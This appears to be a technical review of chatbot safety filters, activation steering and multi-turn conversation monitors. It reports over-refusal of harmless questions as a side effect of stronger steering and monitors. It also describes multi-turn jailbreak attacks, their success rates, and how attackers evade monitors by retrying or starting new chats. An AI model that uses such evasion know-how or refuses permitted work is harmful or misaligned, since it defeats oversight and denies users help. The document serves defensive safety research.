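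The drop in Qwen2's mathematics score is surprising, because Tran and colleagues say the model kept its abilities. Three other steering methods lowered the score to almost the same level, between 12.4 and 13.1. Cutting BarrierSteer's strength tenfold didn't restore the score, so the cause may be something the steering experiments had in common rather than the barrier.

Stronger steering blocks more attacks but also makes the model refuse more harmless questions. On Qwen2, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.7%, but refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 29% to 60%. At α = 1, the attack succeeded 2.7% of the time, the model refused 77% of the harmless questions, and its MMLU score fell to 37.8.

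BarrierSteer added 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrected, while SAP, an earlier method that searches for a safe state step by step, added 191 milliseconds.

### A system without momentum

Control engineers usually write the movement of a system as

d*h*/d*t* = *f*(*h*) + *g*(*h*) × *u*

where *f* is what the system does by itself and *g* is how the control input affects it. For a car, *f* includes the fact that it keeps rolling. BarrierSteer uses d*h*/d*t* = *u*, so in its equations the state goes wherever the correction sends it. The model's own movement appears only as the value that the correction should stay close to.

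A car that obeyed this equation would have no momentum, so a filter could move it away from the obstacle at the last moment. Its stopping distance would be zero, and the backward reachable tube would be no larger than the failure set. The barrier therefore only has to detect unsafe states, without predicting them. It is trained accordingly, with one penalty that raises the scores of safe examples and another that lowers the scores of unsafe ones. Neither penalty uses the movement from one token to the next, so any early warning comes only from labelling whole replies.

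A real language model has something like momentum. After the correction, the remaining layers choose a token, and the model computes its next state from the whole text so far. The barrier condition does not limit where that state will be. Tran and colleagues say their approximation holds for only one step, so they check again at every token.

The control equations may still contribute to the correction. When Tran and colleagues used the same barrier only as a trigger and pushed the activations in a fixed direction, the defence was substantially weaker, so choosing the direction and size of each push from the barrier's gradient clearly helps. Using the gradient moves activations across a classifier's boundary more effectively, but it doesn't predict where the conversation is going.

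*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (October 2026) keeps the term *f*. It models a transformer as a system that changes from layer to layer, with depth in place of time, and includes both the attention between tokens and the processing within each token. The filter adjusts the first token, but the safety score depends on the last, so a correction changes how fast the score is moving before it changes the score itself, much as a brake changes a car's speed before it changes the distance to an obstacle. The filter's equations account for the resulting need to act early.

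Its rule uses a barrier-Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the score *h* approaches a chosen margin ε:

*V*(*h*) = ln(*h* / (*h* − ε))

In the simulation, ε is 0.1, and the filter is designed to restore a distance of 0.3 whenever the score drops below that value. At *h* = 0.2, the score must rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time, while at *h* = 0.4 it may fall by up to 0.28. An ordinary barrier would let the score fall at either point, though more slowly near the boundary.

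The simulated transformer had two tokens and one attention head, and the safety score was a simple formula. Under adversarial disturbances of size 0.10, the ordinary filter let the score cross the safety boundary in 55% of runs and the strict one in 18%. With disturbances twice as large, the figures were 78% and 65%. The strict filter also used 56 times as much control effort. The proof assumes corrections can be as large as necessary, and it excludes prompts where the score is already falling too fast. The paper makes no claim about deployed models.

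So the filter with realistic dynamics has run only on a toy system. The filter that works on real models does not include dynamics, and both filters operate within a single reply.

### A monitor and a fallback trained together

ReGuard, the guardrail of Pandya and colleagues, replaces the model's proposed action instead of adjusting its activations. They trained ReGuard, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It estimates the safety value that each action leads to in a given situation.

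This estimate serves as both a monitor and a fallback policy. If a proposed action has a positive estimate, ReGuard lets it through. Otherwise, ReGuard takes the action with the highest estimate. When the action is text, ReGuard combines its estimate with the original model's next-token predictions to keep the text readable.

In the driving test, the model read a written description of a road with obstacles and chose how to steer. Driving by itself, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and instructions to act as a safety filter, did so in 39.5%. A version of ReGuard that received the exact positions instead of text did so in 85.2%.

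ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. The monitor approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could still recover, but rejected only 56% of those from which the fallback went on to fail. It therefore seldom intervened needlessly, but often overestimated the fallback's ability to recover. The value estimate in BRT-Align errs in the opposite direction because it predicts what will happen if the model gets no help.

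The shopping test shows why actions have to be judged by their consequences. The agent had to get a basket under 50 dollars by removing at most five items before checkout. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters removed some items but left larger ones, and was still over budget when it ran out of removals. A content filter would not have flagged any single removal. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, compared with five for the small model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any training for the task, so a capable model may recover by itself on familiar problems.

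### One step ahead is too late

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a monitor checks only whether it will hit the obstacle within the next second. At 40 metres from the obstacle, the monitor does nothing, because another second would still leave 20 metres to spare. It raises the alarm at 20 metres, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the obstacle at 14 metres per second. A monitor that checks the safety value would have intervened at 40 metres, the last point at which braking could still prevent the collision.

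Pandya and colleagues tested this by training a guard in the style of Llama Guard to detect whether the next action would cause a failure. By itself, the guard could only stop the agent, so it had the lowest failure rate but brought no more runs safely to the goal. They then paired it with a fallback that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The success rate still barely improved, because the guard handed over control when there was too little room left to turn.

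ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three language models it protected, although Pandya and colleagues trained it with only one of them. Its monitor had learned to intervene early enough for its own fallback to work.

The same applies to the popcorn conversation, where even a perfect fallback wouldn't help if the filter switched to it only after the child had started the microwave.

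### Advice that someone has to follow

In the test closest to a conversation, the language model is a passenger in a car driven by another model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReGuard can influence the car only through the sentences it writes. In one version, the driver has no special instructions. In the other, the driver follows only advice that sounds urgent.

| Driver | Advice | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
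|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when its monitor raised an alarm | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Needs urgency | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard, when its monitor raised an alarm | 41.6% | 57.1% |

ReGuard gave advice at 62% of the steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the driver who needed urgency, which is far more often than a chatbot could interrupt its user. It also adapted its advice to the second driver by stressing the danger of the obstacle and putting the recommended action in capitals.

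However, the researchers put the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, using the version that had the exact positions. The test therefore measures whether ReGuard can persuade a driver, not whether it can work out what the driver should do. In a second experiment, an assistant gave advice at every step. The ordinary driver reached the goal 84.9% of the time with ReGuard and 82.4% with the small Llama model, which had no safety training but was given the same correct action. Most of the benefit therefore came from being given the correct action. Safety training helped more with the driver who needed urgency, raising the success rate from 42.9% to 53.3%.

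Chatbots seldom have a reliable source for the correct answer. Advice also becomes manipulation if a system learns to say whatever makes people comply, and a safety margin based only on collisions would reward the system for doing so.

### What recovery means in a conversation

Full braking is a good fallback for a car almost everywhere, but each of a chatbot's possible fallbacks is safe in some conversations and harmful in others.

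Asking a clarifying question works when the danger depends on a fact the user knows, such as what the bowl is made of. It does not protect against a user who lies about the purpose of a request. Redirecting the child to a cold snack removes the hazard without needing the answer, but the child may still want popcorn.

If the chatbot has already told the child to take a bowl, it can correct itself by saying that the bowl must contain no metal. Correction is also the natural response when a chatbot has been endorsing a user's delusion, though the experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues suggests that repairing one reply has only a small effect. When a user is collecting dangerous instructions, a correction could be the worst choice, since it might fix an error that had made the instructions useless.

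Referring someone to help brings in a person who can see what the chatbot can't, such as an adult who can walk into the kitchen. It works only if that person is available and the user contacts them. Ending the chat is a safe fallback if the only risk is harmful text, but if somebody could get hurt, it can remove help while the danger continues. The child in the kitchen would be left with the chatbot's last instruction, and a user in crisis would lose a source of support just when the filter rated the danger highest.

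No reply can undo some harms. A user who has read a set of instructions still has them after the chatbot apologises. If the instructions are incomplete, the chatbot can withhold the rest, so recovery is possible until the user has enough to act. Money that an agent has sent to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and a deleted file may have no backup. The filter has to intervene before the agent carries out these actions.

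A chatbot's replies can still limit the damage after a failure. Once the microwave is on fire, the chatbot should tell the child to keep the door shut, switch off the power if that is safe, and get help. The safety value from the four-state example can't favour this reply, because every reply from that point scores −1. Designers could change this by making the margin depend on severity, with −1 for a fire that stays inside the microwave and −5 for one that spreads through the kitchen. The same calculation would then favour replies that keep the fire small.

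### Whether steering lasts over many turns

A correction that works in one reply might weaken over a long conversation, as written instructions often do. Or its effect might build up, because every steered reply stays in the context and becomes part of the input for the next one.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B was steered to bring a given concept, such as islands or mathematics, into its replies over 20 turns. The usual steering method adds a fixed direction to the activations at every token. This direction is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. The new method, CCS, first removes the parts of the direction that also vary with other concepts, such as topic and style. The table gives the share of replies at the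 start and end of the conversations.

| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Usual steering | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

The instruction faded while the writing stayed fluent. Steering did the reverse. The concept remained as strong as before, but the text deteriorated, and with the usual method the model got caught in loops of repetition. CCS slowed this decline without stopping it. A safety filter with the same weakness would keep its users safe and give them steadily worse answers. (Xenos and colleagues used 30 conversations per method, and bringing up islands is a much easier goal than avoiding harm.)

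A filter that corrects only when necessary should do less damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model a hostile system prompt to be dishonest or to dismiss people's feelings, and used steering to counteract it. One method pushed every token by the same amount. Two others measured each token's position ρ along the direction from dishonest to honest, or from dismissive to compassionate, and moved only tokens below a threshold *m*. One of these two moved the token to a set target. The other moved it by 2α(*m* − ρ), where α is the strength, so a token just below the threshold hardly moved. With α = 1, *m* = 0 and ρ = −0.2, for example, this method moves the token by 0.4, to +0.2.

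All three methods kept the model honest over 5 turns and compassionate over 10. The constant push caused the most repetition, and with it the model's replies to a distressed user became less coherent as the conversation continued. The two selective methods preserved coherence, and the one that scales its correction caused the least repetition. These results are encouraging for BarrierSteer and activation capping, which are also selective, but the comparison didn't include them. The simulated users weren't trying to defeat the steering.

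Earlier turns can also weaken steering. In *DIAL*'s ten-turn test, its method scored 0.65 points lower on a two-point scale over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked separately.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested steering against attackers who adapt over several turns. They generated about 18,000 documents in which an AI system follows the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, and about as many based on a handbook for careful work that contained no ethical principles. They trained a small add-on to the model on each collection, then subtracted the second add-on from the first to cancel effects of style and format. None of the training documents contained a harmful request or an attack.

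On Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting adapters increased the share of multi-turn attacks stopped by about 30 percentage points over the undefended model. Steering along a simple refusal direction achieved less than a third of that gain. Inserting long passages from books between a safety instruction and a single-turn attack weakened the instruction's effect until the model did worse than with no instruction. The adapters, which act at every token, kept working.

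The adapters had considerable side effects. One version raised the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions by 7 to 35 percentage points, depending on the random starting point of training. It also lowered the model's success rate on programming tasks by about 20 points, from 46%.

Lowet and Kurzeja suggest keeping the steering strength low and raising it when a user persists with attacks, so that the chatbot can keep helping with harmless requests instead of ending the chat. They compared fixed strengths, so their results don't show how well a conversation recovers when the strength changes partway through. The strength would also have to increase before the model gave away anything useful to the attacker, which requires a monitor that can recognise an attack from the turns leading up to it.

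## Monitors that read the whole conversation

The most direct way to recognise a gradual attack is to have a language model reread the transcript before every reply and judge where the conversation is heading. Because this trajectory monitor uses the full transcript, it doesn't need a compact state or an equation for how the conversation moves. That makes it the main alternative to the barrier filter of Hu and colleagues, which scores each user message against a condensed record of the earlier ones.

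### Two readings of the same transcript

Before every reply, the model in *TRACE*, also called TRACE, writes an assessment that the user doesn't see. It looks for eleven signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a gradual narrowing towards something harmful. It then makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that the user wants something harmful, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2 the model answers normally, at 3 it gives only general information, and at 4 or 5 it declines.

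The harmless reading matters most in ambiguous cases. Among turns where the model rated the harmful reading 5 or 6, it shifted from declining to answering as its rating of the harmless reading rose from 2 to 8. A detector with a single danger score would have treated these turns alike.

The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an example assessment for each turn, using only the transcript up to that point. Llama-3.1-8B first learned to imitate these assessments. Reinforcement learning then refined it, penalizing a risk score one point too low twice as much as a score one point too high.

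The table compares attack success rates on 120 harmful goals. The undefended model is also Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Undefended | Barrier filter | TRACE | Defences trained on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% | TRACE |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% | Both |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% | Both |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% | TRACE |
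| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% | TRACE |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% | Neither |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% | Neither |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% | |

The barrier filter ran with its threshold at zero, the lenient setting. A stricter threshold would probably have stopped more attacks, but the filter already refused too many harmless prompts. On PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the undefended model fully answered 93.2%, TRACE 93.0% and the filtered model 82.5%. On XSTest, the three scored almost the same.

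In the table, the filter nearly stops ICON but hardly affects Chain-of-Attacks, probably because it recognises the style of some attacks and not of others. The filter learned from attacks on a different model, but this can't explain the difference, since the guarded model is the same in every row.

TRACE was trained on more of the attacks than the filter was, so the fairest comparison uses FITD and AMA, which were new to both defences. The filter cut the average success rate of these two attacks from about 65% to 53%, and TRACE cut it to 20%. TRACE is clearly the better defence, but the test doesn't isolate the reason, because TRACE uses a model of 8 billion parameters that writes about 520 tokens of reasoning per turn during attacks, while the filter is far smaller and writes nothing. A barrier function learned by a model of TRACE's size might do much better than the one tested.

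Both over-refusal tests consist of single prompts, so they leave out long, harmless conversations that keep returning to a sensitive subject, which are the case a trajectory monitor is most likely to get wrong.

### A third party in the conversation

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) leaves the assistant unchanged and adds a separate monitor called TrajSafe. After each user message, TrajSafe either outputs nothing or writes an instruction to the assistant. The instruction can be to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, steer towards a related but harmless goal, or refuse. In the popcorn conversation, TrajSafe could instruct the assistant to ask what the bowl is made of.

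Training has two stages. In the first, the monitor learns the format and the range of possible instructions from simulated dialogues. Guo and colleagues also train a second model to play a malicious user, because ordinary models tend to drop the role. In the second stage, the monitor practises on live conversations between that user and the assistant. At a given point it tries several instructions, follows each to the end of the conversation, and receives the reward

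*R* = ½ × (1 − *h*) + ½ × *s*

Here *h* is how harmful the finished conversation is, from 0 to 1, and *s* rewards restraint. In a harmless conversation, *s* is 1 if the monitor stays silent. A single intervention in five turns lowers *s* to 0.24, so the reward drops from 1 to 0.62 even if nothing harmful happens. In a malicious conversation that ends harmlessly, the monitor earns the full reward for one or two interventions, 0.7 for four and 0.5 for none.

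That last rule favors intervention even when the assistant would have refused on its own. Without TrajSafe, GPT-5-mini produced harmful content in only 14% of malicious conversations, yet TrajSafe intervened in 27% of turns in malicious conversations.

The tests used 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios with a simulated user. The table compares TrajSafe with the version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available guard model from OpenAI, that screens user messages.

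| Assistant | Malicious conversations with harmful content: no monitor / guard / TrajSafe | Harmless conversations with a refusal: no monitor / guard / TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% / 30% / 10% | 9% / 55% / 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% / 14% / 1% | 21% / 62% / 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% / 6% / 1% | 12% / 53% / 15% |

TrajSafe is much better on both counts. Part of the difference may be that the guard could only trigger a fixed warning to the assistant, while TrajSafe wrote advice for the situation. TrajSafe's training scenarios also came from the same source as the test scenarios. The gap narrowed on an unrelated benchmark, where harmful content appeared in 15% of conversations for Llama-3.1-8B when TrajSafe was the monitor, 33% with the guard, and 73% without a monitor.

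The assistants kept nearly all of their general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 68.7% to 68.3%, even though TrajSafe intervened on 13% of the questions. The losses were mostly in law and medicine, where the monitor sometimes treated an exam question as a real patient's case and had the assistant recommend a specialist.

### Emotional direction within a reply

A chatbot may harm a distressed child even when the child requests nothing forbidden. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) designed GAUGE, a detector for replies that sound supportive but reinforce despair. At each token, GAUGE records the probabilities that the chatbot assigns to a fixed list of emotion words, whether or not it then writes them. GAUGE averages the logarithm of each word's probability over the reply to get a list of numbers *z*. It uses dialogues that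 people have labelled safe or harmful to set a reference direction λ, moving it towards the *z* of harmful dialogues and away from the *z* of safe ones. The main risk score is the cosine of the angle between λ and *z*, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

GAUGE ranked a harmful dialogue above a safe one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for guessing. Its F1 score was 0.64, but HateBERT, an older classifier that ranked dialogues hardly better than chance, got 0.63.

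In a second test, GAUGE missed only 6% of 299 requests that are unsuitable for children, while Llama Guard 3 missed 97%. But Park and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test, and a detector that flagged every reply would have missed none. They also acknowledge that a kind sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may raise GAUGE's score, because it makes negative words more probable.

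Park and colleagues describe harm that builds up over repeated interactions, but GAUGE measures a "trajectory" over the tokens of one reply. An operator could compare the scores of successive replies to look for a trend, but their tests don't cover this.

### What remains of the control scheme

| Monitor | State | Prediction | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | The transcript, which the model assesses afresh each turn | None, although a risk score of 3 marks a harmful direction before a harmful request | A limited answer or a refusal |
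| TrajSafe | The transcript and the monitor's own earlier instructions | Implicit in the choice of instruction | An instruction to the assistant |
| GAUGE | Probabilities of emotion words during one reply | None | A refusal |

The control vocabulary adds little to TRACE and GAUGE beyond new names. TRACE was trained on assessments of the transcript so far, so its labels don't depend on how a conversation ended. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a similar model that assesses the user's intent, makes a decision and then replies. One version of its reward checks the decision against whether the conversation is actually an attack, which is closer to labeling early turns by what they lead to.

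The vocabulary is more useful for TrajSafe, which tries several instructions from the same point and follows each to the end. A safety value is supposed to summarise this comparison. The branching also reduced the share of malicious conversations with Llama-3.1-8B that contained harmful content from 20% to 10%. However, TrajSafe learns what works against its simulated users, not against the worst possible user, and it never estimates whether harm is still avoidable.

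Control theory also suggests training a monitor on the later consequences of each decision. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on the monitor from *One Turn Too Late*, which decides at each turn whether to block. They trained versions whose reward covered only the current turn, a few later turns, or the rest of the conversation. The versions performed nearly the same once each had its own alarm threshold, probably because the reward for each turn already reflects whether blocking there was right, so later rewards add little. All versions read the same history, so the experiment tested the training signal, not the value of earlier turns as evidence.

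*SpecGuard* (2026) argues for formal methods on different grounds. Existing monitors run on live conversations but don't explicitly define violations that unfold over several turns. Published lists of attack patterns define violations, but not in a form that a program can check. The paper proposes explicit temporal rules that a program can check. For example, a kitchen rule might require the chatbot to name a safe container before it tells anyone to start a microwave. An engineer can read and correct such a rule much more easily than a learned score, but someone has to think of the hazard before writing the rule.

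### Forty chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks every turn can make an error at every turn, so it is more likely to wrongly flag a longer conversation. Suppose it flags 0.5% of harmless turns. If its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%, of harmless 40-turn conversations and 39% of harmless 100-turn conversations. To flag only 0.5% of harmless 40-turn conversations, it could flag only about one harmless turn in 8,000.

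In practice, a monitor's errors are correlated across turns, because successive checks read almost the same text. A monitor that misjudges a nurse's question about overdoses at turn 10 will probably misjudge it again at turn 11. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer conversations than they would if errors were independent. In the extreme case, the monitor would flag only 0.5% of harmless conversations, but would flag those at every turn. Even so, the forecaster of Lin and colleagues raised false alarms more often in longer conversations.

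TrajSafe intervened in about 5% of harmless turns. If these errors were independent, it would intervene at least once in 87% of harmless 40-turn conversations. How much this matters depends on the intervention. Users might put up with an unnecessary question about their purpose, but not with a monitor that ended the chat.

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for two flagged turns in a row. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, this rule raises a false alarm in about 0.1% of harmless 40-turn conversations (39 neighbouring pairs × 0.005²). The rule also delays detection. If the monitor recognises a dangerous turn 80% of the time, it needs an average of 2.8 dangerous turns to produce two flags in a row, compared with 1.25 for one flag. When errors cluster, the rule prevents fewer false alarms because the second flag often repeats the first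 mistake.

Statisticians have a more general way to accumulate evidence. At each turn, the monitor divides the new message's probability in an attack by its probability in a harmless conversation, both given the conversation so far, and multiplies the result into a running total that starts at 1. In a harmless conversation, the chance that the total ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the conversation lasts. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, doesn't require the turns to be independent. But if each turn of an attack triples the total, it takes five turns to pass 200, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 200 would be too late to stop an attack that succeeds at turn 4.

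The two readings in TRACE resemble the two terms of this ratio. TRACE's plausibility ratings aren't probabilities, though, so the 0.5% limit doesn't apply to them.

A monitor that judges each conversation once, after it ends, has the same false-alarm rate at any length. By then, though, the user has read every reply, so the verdict can lead to a ban or a review but can't prevent the harm. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence with a shorter delay, which evaluates each reply only after sending it and uses the result at the next turn. The paper argues that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a violation. The defence fails when the reply contains the last piece the user needed.

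### Whether the history helps

The results for TRACE and TrajSafe don't show how much a monitor gains from the earlier turns, because the guard models in both comparisons also read those turns. A clean test would run one monitor twice on the same conversations, with and without the earlier turns. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* ran a test close to this one, using a detector that did best on single turns.

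*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) compares monitoring an explicit state with reading the full transcript. The paper's monitor tracks how far a conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. On 972 conversations with attacks from human testers, a small network built on these signals ranked an attack above a harmless conversation 91.9% of the time. Among models that read the whole transcript, a small version of Qwen3Guard scored 99.7% without any training for the task, while a small Llama Guard 3 scored 69.5%. Whether reading the transcript beat tracking the state therefore depended on the model reading it. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in style may have raised all three scores.

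A monitor can also appear to track the course of a conversation when it is only measuring length. Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, a well-known test collection, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that counts turns makes no mistakes. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a similar problem in its own data. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so any measure that grows with length will seem to predict the outcome.

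### More turns or more attempts

A long conversation gives an attacker more attempts and more room to build up to a request. If most of the success comes from the extra attempts, monitoring the build-up helps little. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) limited five multi-turn attack methods to ten messages with no restarts, where the original set-ups had allowed up to fifty. The success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target model. The other two changed by less than 8 points.

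Attackers can also succeed with single messages if they can keep trying. In *TRACE*, an automated attack that sent only single messages to the undefended Llama-3.1-8B succeeded for 67.5% of goals within three attempts and 90.8% within ten. X-Teaming also reached 90.8%, using three conversations per goal of up to seven turns each.

But some evidence points to the build-up itself. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt each and found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts with similar aims. Guo and colleagues put each malicious goal to the assistant either in one request or over several turns. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content for 10% of the single requests and in 86% of the conversations. Four independent attempts at 10% would give only 34%, so repetition doesn't account for the difference. (Their single requests were blunt, however, and a disguised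 one might have worked more often.)

Wei and colleagues took successful attacks, deleted the earliest user messages, and replayed the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. In more than half of two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough. The deleted messages may still have helped the attacker find the ones that worked. The method probably understates how much history an attack needs, because each shortened version is another attempt, and one of them may succeed by chance.

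So a monitor should count attempts as well as judge where the conversation is heading. It can't count them from the current transcript alone, because editing a message or opening a new chat removes the failed attempt.

### Monitors in use

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag accounts or conversations for trained staff, who read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. The staff can ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible threat to others. Human reviewers can correct an automated monitor's errors, but their review takes longer than a chatbot takes to reply.

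OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT itself to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it interprets a later request. For serious risks of suicide, self-harm or violence, a separate model also writes "safety summaries". These short factual notes are part of the state in control terms, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time.

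OpenAI reports that safe responses in difficult test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread across several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, but OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT needlessly guarded in every later conversation that draws on it, until it expires.

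## What can be guaranteed about a conversation

The filters and monitors described so far have error rates measured in tests, and those rates describe only the conversations tested. Control engineers hope for guarantees. For example, if an automatic brake and the car both work as specified, the car won't hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the driver does. Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem of this form for conversations.

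### A theorem with four conditions

The theorem concerns a safety filter that lets a proposed reply through only if the fallback policy could still keep the conversation safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it. The fallback can therefore keep the conversation safe after every turn, however long the conversation runs. The theorem holds for any chatbot proposing the replies, even one that is trying to do harm.

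It needs four things to be true:

- The conversation starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
- The monitor is right whenever it approves a reply.
- The system correctly predicts how its picture of the situation will change after a reply and the user's response.
- The user does only things that the designers have allowed for.

Any fallback can support the guarantee, but a poor one makes the filter more restrictive. If the chatbot can only end the chat, the filter has to keep the conversation where ending it is safe, so it will intervene often. To find the best fallback, Bajcsy and Fisac set up a game in which the AI chooses replies to keep the lowest future margin as high as possible, while an imagined adversary chooses the user's behaviour to push it as low as possible. The adversary may also exploit anything the AI doesn't know about the user's beliefs and intentions.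 A filter built on the game's exact solution would leave the chatbot at least as much freedom as any other filter with the same guarantee.

The promise is about the AI's own representation of the situation. If the chatbot is certain that the child's bowl is glass and it is in fact metal, the theorem can hold while the microwave burns. Extending it to the kitchen takes a further condition, that the true situation is always among those the AI considers possible. A chatbot could meet this condition by ruling nothing out, but its filter would then hardly ever let it help. (The invariance theorem of Hu and colleagues also assumes a correct predictor of harm, and BarrierSteer's guarantee covers only one step.)

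### An average can hide a fire

Bajcsy and Fisac give this recursion for the value of the game:

*V*(*z*) = max over replies of min over user actions of min(margin(*z*), average of *V*(next state))

The recursion takes the worst case over users but averages over what the AI might observe next, such as a sensor reading or a search result.

Suppose nine in ten of the bowls in the kitchen are glass, and the chatbot doesn't learn which kind the child took until the microwave has started. A glass bowl leads to a value of +1 and a metal one to −1. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the filter approves an instruction that starts a fire one time in ten. With these scores, it would approve any risk of fire below 50%. If the designers had scored the fire at −10, the average would be −0.1 and the filter would have intervened. In a pure worst-case calculation, whether a state counts as safe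 depends only on the sign of the score, not its size.

The theorem survives this, since it simply assumes a correct monitor. But when observations are uncertain, the recursion doesn't supply one.

One fix is to replace the average with the worst possible observation. A chatbot that searches the web would then have to plan for the most misleading page it might find, which could make it very cautious. Another fix is to keep the average but score every safe state 1 and failure 0. The recursion then gives the probability of avoiding failure against the worst user. In this example it is 90%, which the operator can compare with a required level such as 99.9%. I think this is the better fix, but it no longer guarantees that failure never happens.

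### Users who may do anything

If the designers assume no limits on what the user might do, they have to allow for the child hearing "microwave-safe" and taking the metal bowl anyway. No recipe that involves a microwave is then safe, so the chatbot has to refuse. Even refusing doesn't guarantee safety if the child might start the microwave without the chatbot's help, and then no state is safe. If failure is defined only as the model writing harmful text, refusing always works, but the guarantee no longer covers the fire.

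Aviation specifies an operating range, the conditions under which a system has to be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac let the range for a chatbot depend on what the AI believes about the user. Designers could, for example, assume that no user knowingly does something harmful. Once the chatbot has explained why metal is dangerous, the analysis may then assume that the child won't use it. In their framework, a warning can therefore make a reply safe because it narrows what the user might do next.

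The weakness is that the AI has to judge whether the child understood. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model for many different reactions a person might have, but the sample can easily miss the rare reaction that leads to harm.

An operating range is most useful if the operator can check it. A chatbot can ask whether the user has read the warning, but it can't verify that the user means well. Operators could also measure how often real users leave the range and publish that rate next to the guarantee. The rate matters because people who are panicking, deluded or lying are the most likely to fall outside a narrow range, and the filter was meant for many of them.

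### From never to rarely

Ordinary random sampling gives almost any reply some probability, however small. A chatbot that samples its replies therefore can't guarantee that a safe conversation will stay safe (forward invariance) unless a filter catches every bad draft. The realistic alternative is to limit the probability that the conversation becomes unsafe within a stated number of turns.

If each turn carries an independent 0.1% risk of a harmful reply, the risk of at least one harmful reply is about 1% over 10 turns, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. To keep it at 1% over 1,000 turns, the risk per turn would have to be about 0.001%.

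This doesn't require failures at different turns to be independent. *Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* (2026) shows that if the risk is at least 0.1% at every turn, given that nothing has gone wrong before, the chance of getting through 1,000 turns without a failure is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This limit need not hold if 0.1% is only an average, because failures may then cluster in a few conversations, as a monitor's false alarms do.

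So researchers have to measure long conversations directly. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three openly available models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but this didn't reliably predict how they behaved later. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, uses a method from medical statistics to estimate the share of conversations still safe after each turn. It calculates what share of the still-safe conversations remain safe at each turn and multiplies these shares together, which doesn't require assuming that the risk is constant. In models without the training, the share of conversations still safe often fell below half within ten turns.

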